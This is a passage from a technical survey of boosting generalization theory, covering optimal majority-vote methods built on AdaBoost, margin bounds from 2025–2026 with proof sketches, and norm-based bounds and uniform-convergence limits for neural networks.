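| Five | p³ | square root, no logarithm | 1/p² | p | 1 |
| Three | p² | square root, no logarithm | 1/p² | 1 | grows with every region |
| Three | p² | linear, with ln(γ²n/d) | ln(1/p)/p | p · ln(1/p) | 1.4 |

Three runs are therefore enough if a sharper margin bound is available. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025) proved one in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* and used it to obtain the majority of three. Their bound contains ln(γ²n/d). If it contained ln(γn/d) instead, the same calculation would leave an unnecessary factor of ln(1/γ) in the result.

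### Costs and guarantees

The methods differ greatly in computing cost. AdaBoost calls the weak learner once in each of its ln(n)/γ² rounds. The following table applies this to the running example, with δ = 0.05 and the constants in the error set to 1:

| Method | AdaBoost runs | Examples per run | Calls to the weak learner | Order of the error | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,400 | 0.0069 | high probability |
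| Larsen and Ritzert | 57,000 | 667,000 | 76 million | 0.001 | high probability |
| Bagged AdaBoost | 316 | 1,000,000 | 440,000 | 0.001 | high probability |
| Majority of five | 5 | 200,000 | 6,100 | 0.001 | in expectation |
| Majority of three | 3 | 333,000 | 3,800 | 0.001 | in expectation |

In 2026, Høgsgaard proved an upper bound for AdaBoost that matches the lower bound in order of magnitude. The majorities of five and three make more calls to the weak learner than AdaBoost does, but on smaller pieces of the data, so their total work is no greater, and a practitioner can run the pieces in parallel.

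A guarantee in expectation limits the average error over all possible training samples. An average of 0.001 allows an error of 0.02 on one sample in twenty. The high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.01 rules this out, because it still limits the error to about 0.001 on all but at most one sample in a hundred. In their conference slides, Høgsgaard and colleagues listed as an open question whether the majority of five is also optimal with high probability. AdaBoost is suboptimal by a logarithmic factor under either kind of guarantee.

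### The pilot experiments

The 2024 paper also contains the first experiments that compare these algorithms. Høgsgaard and colleagues used decision stumps, ran AdaBoost for 300 rounds on each part of the data, and varied the number of AdaBoost runs from 3 to 29. They averaged over five random seeds and set aside 20% of each real data set for testing. Bagging drew resamples of 95% of the training set's size. There were five data sets:

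| Data set | Examples | Outcome compared with a single AdaBoost run |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 300,000 | separate pieces tended to do better; bagging and Larsen and Ritzert's method did no better or worse |
| Boone | 130,065 | the same |
| Forest Cover | 495,141 | the same |
| Diabetes | 768 | bagging did better; separate pieces did poorly |
| Adversarial | 1,024 draws from 350 points | bagging did better; separate pieces did poorly |

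Training on separate pieces gives poor results on small data because each piece has few examples. Splitting the Diabetes training set into five pieces leaves about 120 patients in each, and splitting it into 29 leaves about 21.

For the adversarial data set, the experimenters programmed a weak learner modeled on the 2023 proof. A sample of 1,024 draws misses about 19 of the 350 points on average, and the weak learner returned whichever suitable classifier did worst on the first 20 points with zero weight. Bagging beat AdaBoost on this data set, which agrees with the theory. But a fifth of the sample misses more than half of the 350 points, so training on separate fifths loses far more from having few examples than it gains from disrupting the weak learner.

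The results on the large data sets are harder to reconcile with the theory. All three methods have the optimal rate, so if AdaBoost's logarithm were hurting it there, all three should have done better than AdaBoost, but only one did. The number of stumps cannot explain the difference either, since bagging used as many as the separate pieces did. Something other than the logarithm probably produced the improvement. *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* acknowledges in its conference text that a weak learner with a constant advantage may be an unrealistic assumption, and it treats the theory as its main contribution.

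### Do real weak learners behave like the adversarial one?

The lower bound needs a weak learner that identifies the points missing from the sample and chooses classifiers that misclassify them. A program that fits decision stumps does neither, because it searches for a small weighted error on the training examples and has no list of all possible inputs. Its errors on other points depend on how the data are arranged, whereas the random classifiers in the proof treat every point separately.

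The size of the effect is also uncertain. The published proof covers only advantages below about 1/72,000, and the error it guarantees is at least 10¹¹ times smaller than d · ln(γ²n/d) / (γ²n). Better constants may be possible, and the adversarial data set suggests that the effect can appear at an ordinary scale with a weak learner designed to cause it. But even if every constant were 1, the logarithm would be only 6.9 at a million examples, and a natural weak learner may never trigger the effect. The lower bound is best read as a limit on what anyone can prove about AdaBoost without further assumptions about the weak learner, and it gives little reason to expect a visible gap on ordinary data.

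Noise is a more practical obstacle, because the results so far assume that some rule labels every input correctly and that the weak learner keeps its advantage on every reweighting. This fails on data like Higgs, where the best methods err on a quarter of the examples. Da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026) dropped these assumptions in *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, where the goal is an error close to that of the best classifier in a reference class. In general, the excess over that classifier's error shrinks like √(d/(γ²n)), apart from logarithms. In the running example this is 0.032 instead of 0.001. If the best classifier has an error of 5%, the excess is about 0.008.

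The upper and lower bounds for noisy data match only up to logarithmic factors, so nobody knows yet which logarithms are necessary. The near-optimal algorithms are impractical. An earlier one calls the weak learner exponentially many times in n, the number of training examples. The 2026 algorithm needs up to about n^(m+3) calls, where m is the number of examples the weak learner requires, which comes to 10²⁴ calls for a million training examples even when m = 1.

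### The γ-VC dimension

The optimal rate d/(γ²n) is a worst case over all base classes of VC dimension d. Da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, replaced d/γ² with a quantity that depends on the particular base class. Here γ is the edge, which is twice the advantage. The γ-VC dimension, which Noga Alon and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the size of the largest set of points such that, for every labeling and weighting of the points, some base classifier has an edge of at least γ. By the minimax theorem, this means that votes over the class can produce any labeling of the points with margins of at least γ. At γ = 1, the γ-VC dimension is the ordinary VC dimension.

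If a set of D points has this property, every labeling of it is weakly learnable, so a strong learner has to learn D unrelated labels from examples. Reaching error ε then takes at least on the order of D/ε examples. Da Cunha and colleagues proved that bagged AdaBoost needs no more than that, up to constants, if D in the upper bound is the dimension at a somewhat smaller edge, a constant fraction of γ. The dimension is at most a constant times d/γ², and some specially built classes reach this order when d is at least of order ln(1/γ), so the 2022 rate is the worst case.

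Simple base classes can be far from the worst case. For decision stumps on p features, the ordinary VC dimension is of order ln p. The γ-VC dimension is at most of order

min( (√p/γ) · ln(p/γ), (ln p)/γ² ).

With 25 features, an edge of 0.01, and constants set to 1, the general formula (ln p)/γ² gives 32,000, while the formula specific to stumps gives 3,900. For a million examples, the error bound falls from 0.032 to 0.004, a factor of about 8. The logarithm separating AdaBoost from the optimal algorithms would be about 3.4, so in this example the choice of base class matters more than the choice between AdaBoost and an optimal algorithm.

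Axis-parallel rectangles behave similarly. For a fixed number of features, their γ-VC dimension grows like 1/γ times powers of ln(1/γ), compared with 1/γ² in the general formula. This is relevant to decision trees because each leaf is such a rectangle, although a whole tree is a richer classifier than a single rectangle.

These results lower the guaranteed error for bagged AdaBoost with simple voters. They don't settle whether plain AdaBoost needs an extra logarithm with stumps, and neither does the 2023 lower bound, because it relies on a base class of random classifiers that nobody would use in practice.

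## 2025–2026: Margin bounds that match their lower bounds

The 2023 lower bound showed that AdaBoost's worst-case error includes one logarithmic factor, but the best upper bound then had two. In the running example, with constants set to 1, the lower bound is 0.007 and the upper bound is 0.16. A smaller gap, for votes over finite base classes, had been open since 2020. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 closed both gaps, up to constant factors.

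### Nearly one logarithm for infinite classes

For an infinite base class, Gao and Zhou's bound multiplies the complexity ratio C = d/(θ²n) by ln(n/d) · ln n, which is 159 in the running example. One of the two logarithms comes from counting label patterns with the Sauer–Shelah lemma, and the other comes from the size of the random committee that stands in for the vote. Høgsgaard and Larsen found a proof without a committee. Write L for the margin loss at θ. Their bound, apart from a small term for δ, is

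true error ≤ L + O( C · Γ + √( L · C · Γ ) ), where Γ = ln(1/C) · (ln ln(1/C))².

The bound holds for every vote and every θ at once. In the running example, ln(1/C) is 6.9 and (ln ln(1/C))² is 3.7, so Γ is 25.8, about a sixth of 159.

The proof replaces the infinite set of votes with a cover, which is a finite list of functions such that every vote stays within θ/2 of some function on the list at every point that matters:

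1. Draw a second, imaginary sample of n examples. If a vote's true error is far above its margin loss, its error on the second sample is probably far above it too. Only the 2n points of the two samples now matter.
2. Build the cover on these 2n points. Where the vote's margin is above θ, the nearby function's margin is above θ/2. Where the vote is wrong, the function's margin is at most θ/2. A vote that does much worse on the second sample therefore has a nearby function that does much worse there as well, if we count margins of at most θ/2 as errors.
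3. Take one function on the list and divide the 2n points into two samples at random. Chernoff's inequality, which is sharper than Hoeffding's for rare events, shows that the two halves are unlikely to differ by much.
4. Apply the union bound to the whole list. The logarithm of its length takes the place of the logarithm of the number of committees.

The bound then depends on how short the list can be. Høgsgaard and Larsen shorten it by clipping, which replaces every value above θ with θ and every value below −θ with −θ. This works because the proof only uses whether a margin is above θ, at most 0, or in between. Without clipping, the list has to approximate values between −1 and 1 to within θ/2, and the bound contains ln(θn/d), which is 9.2 in the running example. With clipping, the range shrinks with θ as well, which reduces the logarithm to ln(θ²n/d), or 6.9. The difference is small, but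 only the smaller logarithm gives the optimal rate for the majority of three AdaBoost runs.

The factor (ln ln(1/C))² comes from a theorem of Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin about the length of such lists. Their theorem has a free parameter ε between 0 and 1. For clipped votes, it limits the logarithm of the list's length to the order of

d/(θε)² · (ln(1/C))^(1+ε).

A small ε brings the power of the logarithm close to 1 but makes 1/ε² large. Høgsgaard and Larsen set ε = 1/ln ln(1/C), which makes (ln(1/C))^ε equal to the constant e and leaves the factor 1/ε² = (ln ln(1/C))².

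### The terms that the 1998 proof dropped

For finite base classes, C is ln|H|/(θ²n). Grønlund and colleagues had conjectured in 2020 that their lower bound, with its square-root term √(L · C · ln(1/L)), was the correct formula. Larsen and Schalburg proved in November 2025 that it is, up to constants. With high probability, every vote satisfies

true error ≤ L + O( C · ln(1/C) + √( L · C · ln(e/L) ) )

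for every θ above √(e · ln|H| / n), which is 0.005 in the running example. A term for δ is again omitted.

The proof returns to the 1998 method, which replaces the vote f with a committee g of N voters drawn at random according to their weights. Each voter's chance of being right on an example depends only on f's margin there. g can misrepresent f in two ways. It overshoots if its margin is above θ/2 although f's margin is low, and it undershoots if its margin is at most θ/2 although f's margin is high. On new data, the following equation is exact:

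true error of f = P(g ≤ θ/2) + P(g > θ/2 and f ≤ 0) − P(g ≤ θ/2 and f > 0),

where f and g stand for the two margins on a new example. The margin loss satisfies the same equation on the training set, with θ in place of 0. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves three differences:

| Difference | Positive term | Negative term |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | g ≤ θ/2 on new data | g ≤ θ/2 on the training set |
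| Overshoots | f ≤ 0 and g > θ/2 on new data | f ≤ θ and g > θ/2 on the training set |
| Undershoots | f > θ and g ≤ θ/2 on the training set | f > 0 and g ≤ θ/2 on new data |

The 1998 proof dropped the negative terms for overshoots and undershoots. This is valid in an upper bound, but it leaves two rounding errors of up to exp(−θ²N/8), which become negligible only when the committee size N is about ln n/θ².

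Larsen and Schalburg keep both negative terms and treat overshoots and undershoots in the same way. For overshoots:

1. Define a function φ of f's margin. At margins of 0 or less, φ is the probability that g's margin exceeds θ/2. Between 0 and θ it falls in a straight line to 0, and above θ it stays at 0.
2. On new data, the probability of an overshoot is at most the average of φ. On the training set, it is at least the average of φ, because overshoots become more likely as f's margin rises and φ does not.
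3. The difference between the two terms is therefore at most the average of φ on new data minus its average on the training set. Rademacher complexity, the tool behind the 2002 bound, limits such a difference to the order of φ's steepest slope times √(ln|H|/n).
4. φ is never larger than about exp(−θ²N/8), so its slope is of order exp(−θ²N/c)/θ for some constant c. The difference is at most of order exp(−θ²N/c) · √C.

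The rounding term is now multiplied by √C, which is 0.030 in the running example. For a committee of 2,000 voters, the term was 0.164 with the figures from the 1998 proof and is now 0.005, apart from constants.

A smaller committee is then enough. The committee's own difference is of order √((L + exp(−θ²N/c)) · N · ln|H| / n) plus a linear term. Once the exponential is below L, adding voters only increases this difference, so the proof uses on the order of ln(e/L)/θ² voters. With L = 0.05 and constants set to 1, this is 400 voters instead of 1,380.

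Larsen and Schalburg developed this technique for halfspaces earlier the same year, in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025). Halfspaces are classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. The paper proved the first matching bound for them in terms of the margin, the margin loss, the failure probability and n.

### Where the finite-class match holds

With constants set to 1, the new upper bound adds 0.020 to a margin loss of 0.05, while the 2020 lower bound as published adds 0.024. The lower bound does not contradict the upper bound, because it covers only samples larger than (ln|H|/θ²)^(1+c) for a constant c above 0. In that range, the ln n in the published lower bound's C · ln n term differs from ln(1/C) by at most a constant factor. Larsen and Schalburg checked the 2020 proof and found that it supports a more general lower bound with ln(1/C), which has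 the same form as their upper bound.

This lower bound requires L and θ to lie between 1/|H| and a small constant c, and n to lie between ln|H|/(cθ²) and 2^(|H|^c). The running example, with 10,000 base classifiers and a million training examples, meets the upper limit on n only if c is at least 0.33. Some upper limit is unavoidable because votes over |H| base classifiers can produce at most 2^(|H|²) different prediction rules. For extremely large n, the elementary finite-class bound, which has no ln n, would therefore fall below this lower bound.

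Larsen and Schalburg concede that the gap they closed was small, but their bound removes the need to choose between the 2002 and 2013 bounds, each of which was smaller for some votes. Because L · ln(e/L) is at most 1, the new square-root term is at most √C. The linear term is at most 0.74 · √C, so with constants set to 1 the new bound adds at most 1.74 times as much as the 2002 bound.

### AdaBoost's worst-case error

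AdaBoost with a weak learner needs only the case L = 0, because all its training margins exceed γ/2 after ln(n)/γ² rounds. In July 2026, Høgsgaard proved that its error is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

d · ln(γ²n/d) / (γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n.

This removes the factor (ln ln(1/C))² and matches the 2023 lower bound. The result follows from a new margin bound for votes whose training margins are all above θ, and its proof is much shorter than the one with covers:

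1. Suppose that some vote has margins above θ on all n training examples but a true error of at least ε. Draw a second sample of only m = εn/2 examples. The vote's margin is at most 0 on every one of them with probability at least ε^m.
2. The probability that such a vote exists is therefore at most ε^(−m) times the probability of a clean split, in which some vote has margins above θ on the whole first sample and margins of at most 0 on the whole second sample.
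3. Pool the two samples. Every set of m pooled examples is equally likely to be the second sample, so the probability of a clean split is the share of these sets that some vote can separate from the rest.
4. Suppose that votes can split k pooled examples cleanly in all 2^k ways. Subtract θ/2 from every margin. Some vote then matches any pattern of k coin tosses with an average of at least θ/2. Voting does not add to the base class's ability to match coin tosses, which is at most √(c′d/k) for a constant c′, so k is at most 4c′d/θ².
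5. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, at most about (en/k)^k sets allow a clean split, with k now standing for 4c′d/θ². The total number of sets of m examples is at least ((n + m)/m)^m. After multiplying by ε^(−m), the probability that the bad vote exists is at most about 2^(−m) · (en/k)^k.

Each extra example in the second sample halves the last expression. In the running example, with k = d/θ² = 1,000, the natural logarithm of (en/k)^k is about 7,900, so the expression becomes negligible once m passes about 11,400, which corresponds to an error ε of 0.023. In general, ε is of order k · ln(n/k)/n, and the only logarithm comes from the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

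The usual second sample has n examples, and a bad vote classifies many of them correctly, some with margins between 0 and θ. Step 4 fails for those examples because they lie inside the gap. In Høgsgaard's smaller sample every margin is at most 0, so no pooled example falls in the gap. The proof idea came from work with ChatGPT 5.5, whose contribution the paper calls significant.

Noga Alon and colleagues had bounded the γ-VC dimension of a base class by d/γ² times ln(d/γ) · ln(1/γ), up to constants. Da Cunha and colleagues removed both logarithms with the same kind of coin-toss argument as in step 4.

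The upper bound for AdaBoost covers every d of at least 1 and every advantage γ below 1/2. The matching lower bound requires γ to be below a constant, d to be at least of order ln(1/γ), and n to lie between a constant times d/γ² and exp(exp(c · d)). In the published proof, the constant limiting γ is far below 0.1, so the match in the running example is unproven. The lower bound for the optimal algorithms has the same condition on d, which is necessary in that case. Da Cunha and colleagues note that, for a fixed d, the γ-VC dimension grows at most like (1/γ)^(2 − 2/(d+1)), which is slower than 1/γ². With d = 1 it grows only like 1/γ.

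### The bounds in the running example

The table below lists the successive guarantees for an infinite base class when every training margin is large, with all constants set to 1. The last column gives the number of training examples at which each guarantee falls to 1%.

| Bound | Factor multiplying C | Value at n = 1,000,000 | Value at n = 100,000 | Examples for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Zhou, 2013 | ln(n/d) · ln n | 0.16 | 1.06 | 25 million |
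| Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025 | ln(1/C) · (ln ln(1/C))² | 0.026 | 0.11 | 3.6 million |
| Høgsgaard, 2026 | ln(1/C) | 0.007 | 0.046 | 650,000 |
| Optimal algorithms | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 100,000 |

For finite base classes, the table shows how much each bound adds to the margin loss:

| Bound | L = 0 | L = 0.01 | L = 0.05 | L = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schapire and colleagues, 1998 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
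| Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2002 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Gao and Zhou, 2013 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| Larsen and Schalburg, 2025 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.028 |

The 2025 bound beats the 2002 bound up to a margin loss of about 0.27, compared with 0.024 for the 2013 bound.

### How a logarithm changes the conclusions

The logarithm can determine whether a guarantee is useful. For the same AdaBoost run on 100,000 examples with an infinite class, the 2013 bound is vacuous, while the 2026 bound guarantees an error below 5%.

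In 2022, the best bound for AdaBoost in the running example was about 160 times the bound for the optimal algorithms. Most of this difference came from loose proofs. The 2026 bound reduces it to a factor of 7, the size of the logarithmic factor in the 2023 lower bound.

The choice of margin statistic is the oldest part of the dispute. Consider two votes over the same 10,000 base classifiers and the same million training examples. All of vote A's margins are between 0.05 and 0.06. Vote B has margins above 0.1 on 99% of the examples and margins of 0.01 on the other 1%. Vote A resembles arc-gv with decision stumps, and vote B resembles AdaBoost. With constants set to 1, the bounds on their true error are as follows:

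| Bound | Vote A | Vote B | Smaller for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schapire and colleagues, 1998 | 0.226 | 0.123 | B |
| Breiman, 1999 | 0.051 | 1.27 | A |
| Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2002 | 0.061 | 0.040 | B |
| Gao and Zhou, 2013 | 0.051 | 0.034 | B |
| Larsen and Schalburg, 2025 | 0.021 | 0.024 | A |

Breiman's bound is lower for vote A because it depends on the smallest margin, which is only 0.01 for vote B. The three bounds that are lower for B can exclude the 1% of examples with small margins in exchange for a modest increase in the bound. The 2025 bound is again lower for A, but for a different reason. It replaces ln n = 13.8 with ln(1/C) = 5.6 in the only term that applies to vote A, so A's bound falls by 60%. Vote B's bound falls less because it also includes the margin loss of 0.01, which doesn't depend on the logarithm.

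Grønlund and colleagues gave this kind of reversal as a reason to look for lower bounds. A boosting algorithm that directly minimizes a generalization bound may trade large margins against small ones at the wrong rate if the bound doesn't match its lower bound. Even matching bounds are only guarantees, and vote B could still have the lower true error.

### Unknown constants

The last comparison also depends on the unstated constant in Larsen and Schalburg's theorem. If that constant is larger than 1.42, their bound favors vote B.

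With the constants from the proofs, the 1998 bound is still the smallest of the older finite-class bounds at a margin loss of 0.05. It adds 0.15, compared with 0.18 for the 2002 bound and 0.38 for the 2013 one. The 2025 bound improves on the 1998 bound here only if its constant is below 7.6. That seems doubtful, because one step of the proof requires a committee of at least 32/θ² voters, or 3,200. The term for choosing such a committee, N · ln|H|/n, is 0.029 before any further constant, already more than the 0.020 in the table.

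Høgsgaard's proof allows a similar calculation for AdaBoost. Its constant c′ is at least 1, because a class of VC dimension d can match every pattern of coin tosses on some set of d points. With c′ = 1 and the proof's other constants, the bound for margins of 0.1 is 0.29, compared with 0.007 in the table. For the margin of γ/2 = 0.05 that AdaBoost is guaranteed to reach, the bound is 0.95, which is vacuous. Some of the looseness comes from generous rounding in the proof's final steps. Solving the last inequality directly lowers the bound for margins of 0.1 to 0.24, still about 35 times the value in the table.

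### The open case

No matching bound exists for infinite base classes when some training examples have small margins. The best lower bound is the finite-class bound with d in place of ln|H|, so its square-root term is √(L · C · ln(e/L)). Høgsgaard and Larsen's upper bound has √(L · C · Γ) instead. Larsen and Schalburg think an improvement to ln(e/L) is conceivable but could not extend their technique to this case. Their proof counts committees, and counting them for an infinite class reintroduces the logarithm from the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Høgsgaard's proof does not apply either, because it relies on a gap between 0 and θ that contains no training margins.

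In the running example with d = 10, a margin loss of 0.05 and all constants again set to 1, Høgsgaard and Larsen's bound adds 0.062 to the margin loss and the 2002 bound adds 0.032. The newer bound is the smaller of the two only when fewer than about 1,300 of the million training examples have margins of 0.1 or less. The lower bound adds 0.021, so a matching upper bound would add about a third less than the 2002 bound.

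## 2017–2023: Worst-case bounds applied to neural networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of adjustable weights and applies a simple fixed function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a small batch of training examples. Large networks are often overparameterized, with many more weights than training examples, yet they predict well on new data. Theorists tried to explain this with the kind of margin bound that had worked for votes, but ran into obstacles that have little to do with logarithmic factors.

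### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten categories. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table shows their results without any regularization, meaning without extra measures against overfitting:

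| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

With true labels, all four networks reached 0% training error. Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network still fit 95.2% of the random labels. Regularization did not explain the difference between good and bad generalization either. Random cropping and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the small Inception network's test error on true labels from 14.3% to 11.0%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them.

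A bound cannot explain these results, however sharp its proof, if it depends only on the training error, the sample size and the set of functions that the network can express. For the small Inception network, all three are the same in both runs, so the bound has the same value in both. Any classifier has a true error of 90% on random labels, so a valid bound must be at least 90% for both runs, even though the network trained on true labels has a test error of 14.3%.

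This argument applies to both the VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the whole class. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + p weights can fit any labels on n examples with p input numbers each. For CIFAR-10 this is 103,072 weights, a small fraction of what the networks in the table have. Uniform stability, which limits how much the result of training can change when one example changes, cannot distinguish true labels from random ones either, because it is a property of the training algorithm that holds for all possible labels.

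Boosting had faced a similar problem, since AdaBoost with large trees also fits noisy labels perfectly. The margin bounds avoided it by using the margins of the trained vote.

### A margin bound for networks

A network that sorts images into ten categories outputs a score for each and predicts the category with the highest score. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct category minus the highest other score. Unlike the margins of a vote, network margins have no fixed scale. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing any prediction. A valid bound therefore has to divide the margins by some measure of the size of the weights, a step that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls critical.

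Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measured the size of each layer by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Let s₁, …, s_k be the spectral norms of the k layers. With ReLU layers, their product limits how much the scores can change when the input changes by one unit. Let B be the typical length of an input (the root mean square) and W the largest layer width. With high probability, every network satisfies

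true error ≤ margin loss at θ + Õ( B · R · ln W / (θ√n) ), where R = s₁ · s₂ · … · s_k · ( r₁^(2/3) + … + r_k^(2/3) )^(3/2),

for every θ > 0, apart from a small term for δ. Each r measures how far a layer's weights are from a reference matrix that one fixes in advance, such as the layer's starting weights or zero. It is the sum, over the layer's units, of the lengths of the differences in their incoming weights, divided by the layer's spectral norm.

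The main term has the shape of the 2002 bound for votes, √(ln|H|) / (θ√n), with B · R in place of √(ln|H|). The proof is also related to the older ones:

1. Build a cover of all the networks in the class, one layer at a time.
2. Within a layer, approximate the weight matrix by an average of randomly drawn simple matrices, much as the 1998 proof replaced a vote with a random committee. There are at most 2W² simple matrices to draw from, which contributes ln W.
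3. Each later layer can stretch an error made in an earlier one by its spectral norm. This brings in the product s₁ · … · s_k.
4. Combine covers of all precisions, from coarse to fine. This contributes a factor of ln n.

Bartlett and colleagues give the constants for networks whose norms stay below limits fixed in advance. The bound has a leading constant of 72 and logarithmic factors of ln(2W) · ln n, where W is the width and n is the number of training examples. For W = 1,024 and n = 60,000, the logarithms multiply to 84, or about 6,000 with the constant included.

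To test the bound, they trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked similar in the two cases, but after division by B · R/√n, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, as they should be if the bound measures difficulty. The normalized margins were also much larger for handwritten digits than for CIFAR-10, which is a harder data set. Those for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. The bound therefore distinguishes true labels from random ones, which the VC dimension cannot do. The experiments compared only the relative sizes of the margins and did not use the bound to predict an error rate.

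### How large the norms are

For an ideal network, the logarithms would matter about as much as they do in boosting. If all inputs have length B, no margin can exceed √2 · B · s₁ · … · s_k. Suppose a five-layer network of width 1,024 reached this limit on every training example, with zero as the reference for every layer. With the proof's constants, the main term would still be at least 195 at 60,000 examples, and it could fall below 1 only at about 10 billion examples. Without the ln n factor, about 19 million examples could be enough.

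Actual networks move away from this ideal as the training set grows. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST handwritten digits. They used SGD with batch size 1 and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to the number n of training examples. Even after division by √n, the product grows like √n, and the distance from the starting weights adds to this growth.

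They evaluated the 2017 bound and a similar one that Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues derived in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017). Both bounds rose with n while the test error fell. The last two columns translate the measured rates into the effect of 16 times more data:

| Training set-up | Bounds | Test error | Bounds with 16 times the data | Test error with 16 times the data |
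|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 1 | n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) | 6.6 times as large | 0.30 times as large |
| Batches of 32 | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) | 0.53 times as large | 0.30 times as large |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.066) | n^(−0.35) | 0.83 times as large | 0.38 times as large |

Whether the bounds grow with the training set depends on how the network is trained. With larger batches they shrink, but with an exponent only about half that of the error. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) found that most of the 24 measures it tested correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, so the upward trend is not universal. With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, smaller batches raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude while the test error fell slightly.

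Nagarajan and Kolter left out the logarithmic factors when they computed these values, so the growth comes entirely from the norms. In the first row, the ratio of the bound to the test error grows like n^1.11, or by a factor of 84 when the data increases 54-fold. Removing logarithms worth a factor of 84 would therefore offset only one such increase. Even with θ raised to the median margin, where the margin loss alone is 0.5, the bounds still grew like n^0.48.

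A second measurement shows that the norms have little to do with accuracy. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route through a network, and many theorists regard it as one of the best norms for ReLU networks. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, measured it for ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing. On the smallest training sets, the path norm was about 10⁵ with SGD and about 0.1 with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. When they reduced Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the norm rose to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. The test error barely changed across the three set-ups. The training sets had between 100 and 50,000 examples, so ln n was never more than 11, which is far too small to offset a millionfold difference caused by the choice of optimizer.

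Boosting with a small base class differs from training a neural network because ln|H| or d is fixed before training. The complexity ratio therefore shrinks like 1/n as long as the margins don't shrink. With 100,000 examples and d = 10, the ratio is small enough that the logarithmic factor determines whether the bound is vacuous. The corresponding ratio for a network is B²R²/(θ²n), where R is determined by training. In the MNIST experiment, this ratio grew like n^1.36. Boosting loses its advantage when the trees are large, as they were in the 1998 experiment on letter images.

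The product of norms is also unavoidable for bounds of this type. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the Rademacher complexity of the class of all ReLU networks with s₁ · … · s_k at most r grows at least in proportion to r. A better bound must use more information about the trained network than the norms of its layers.

### Uniform convergence on the classifiers that training finds

A uniform convergence bound has to cover every classifier in the class, even though SGD may never return most of them. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which uniform convergence fails even for the smallest reasonable class, which contains only the classifiers that the algorithm returns on typical training samples.

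The problem uses a linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part and a long noise part with p coordinates. The signal is 2u for the label +1 and −2u for the label −1, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is Gaussian, unrelated to the label, and has a total variance of 32. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, which sets the weights to the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label. With n = 1,000,000 and p = 1 billion, the scores toward the correct label work out as follows:

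| Input | Signal contributes | Noise contributes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| A training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| A training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

The noise contributes 32 on a training example because the weights contain that example's own noise vector. The classifier gets every training example right and misclassifies about 4 in 100,000 new ones. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example makes the classifier get all of them wrong.

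Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of all samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, at least half of all samples remain along with their reversed partners. The classifier trained on such a sample typically has a true error near 0 and an error of 1 on the partner. The bound therefore has to be nearly 1, even though every classifier in the set has a small true error.

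An ordinary norm-based bound does no better. The weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36. With its constant set to 1, the bound's standard term is (weight length × input length) / (margin × √n), which is 0.94 for every n.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. They placed two classes on spheres with radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,000 and 65,000 points. Its test error fell like 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified this entire set, even with about 60,000 points. They conjectured that SGD generally finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale, which makes the test error low, but irregular very close to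 the training points, which makes uniform convergence fail.

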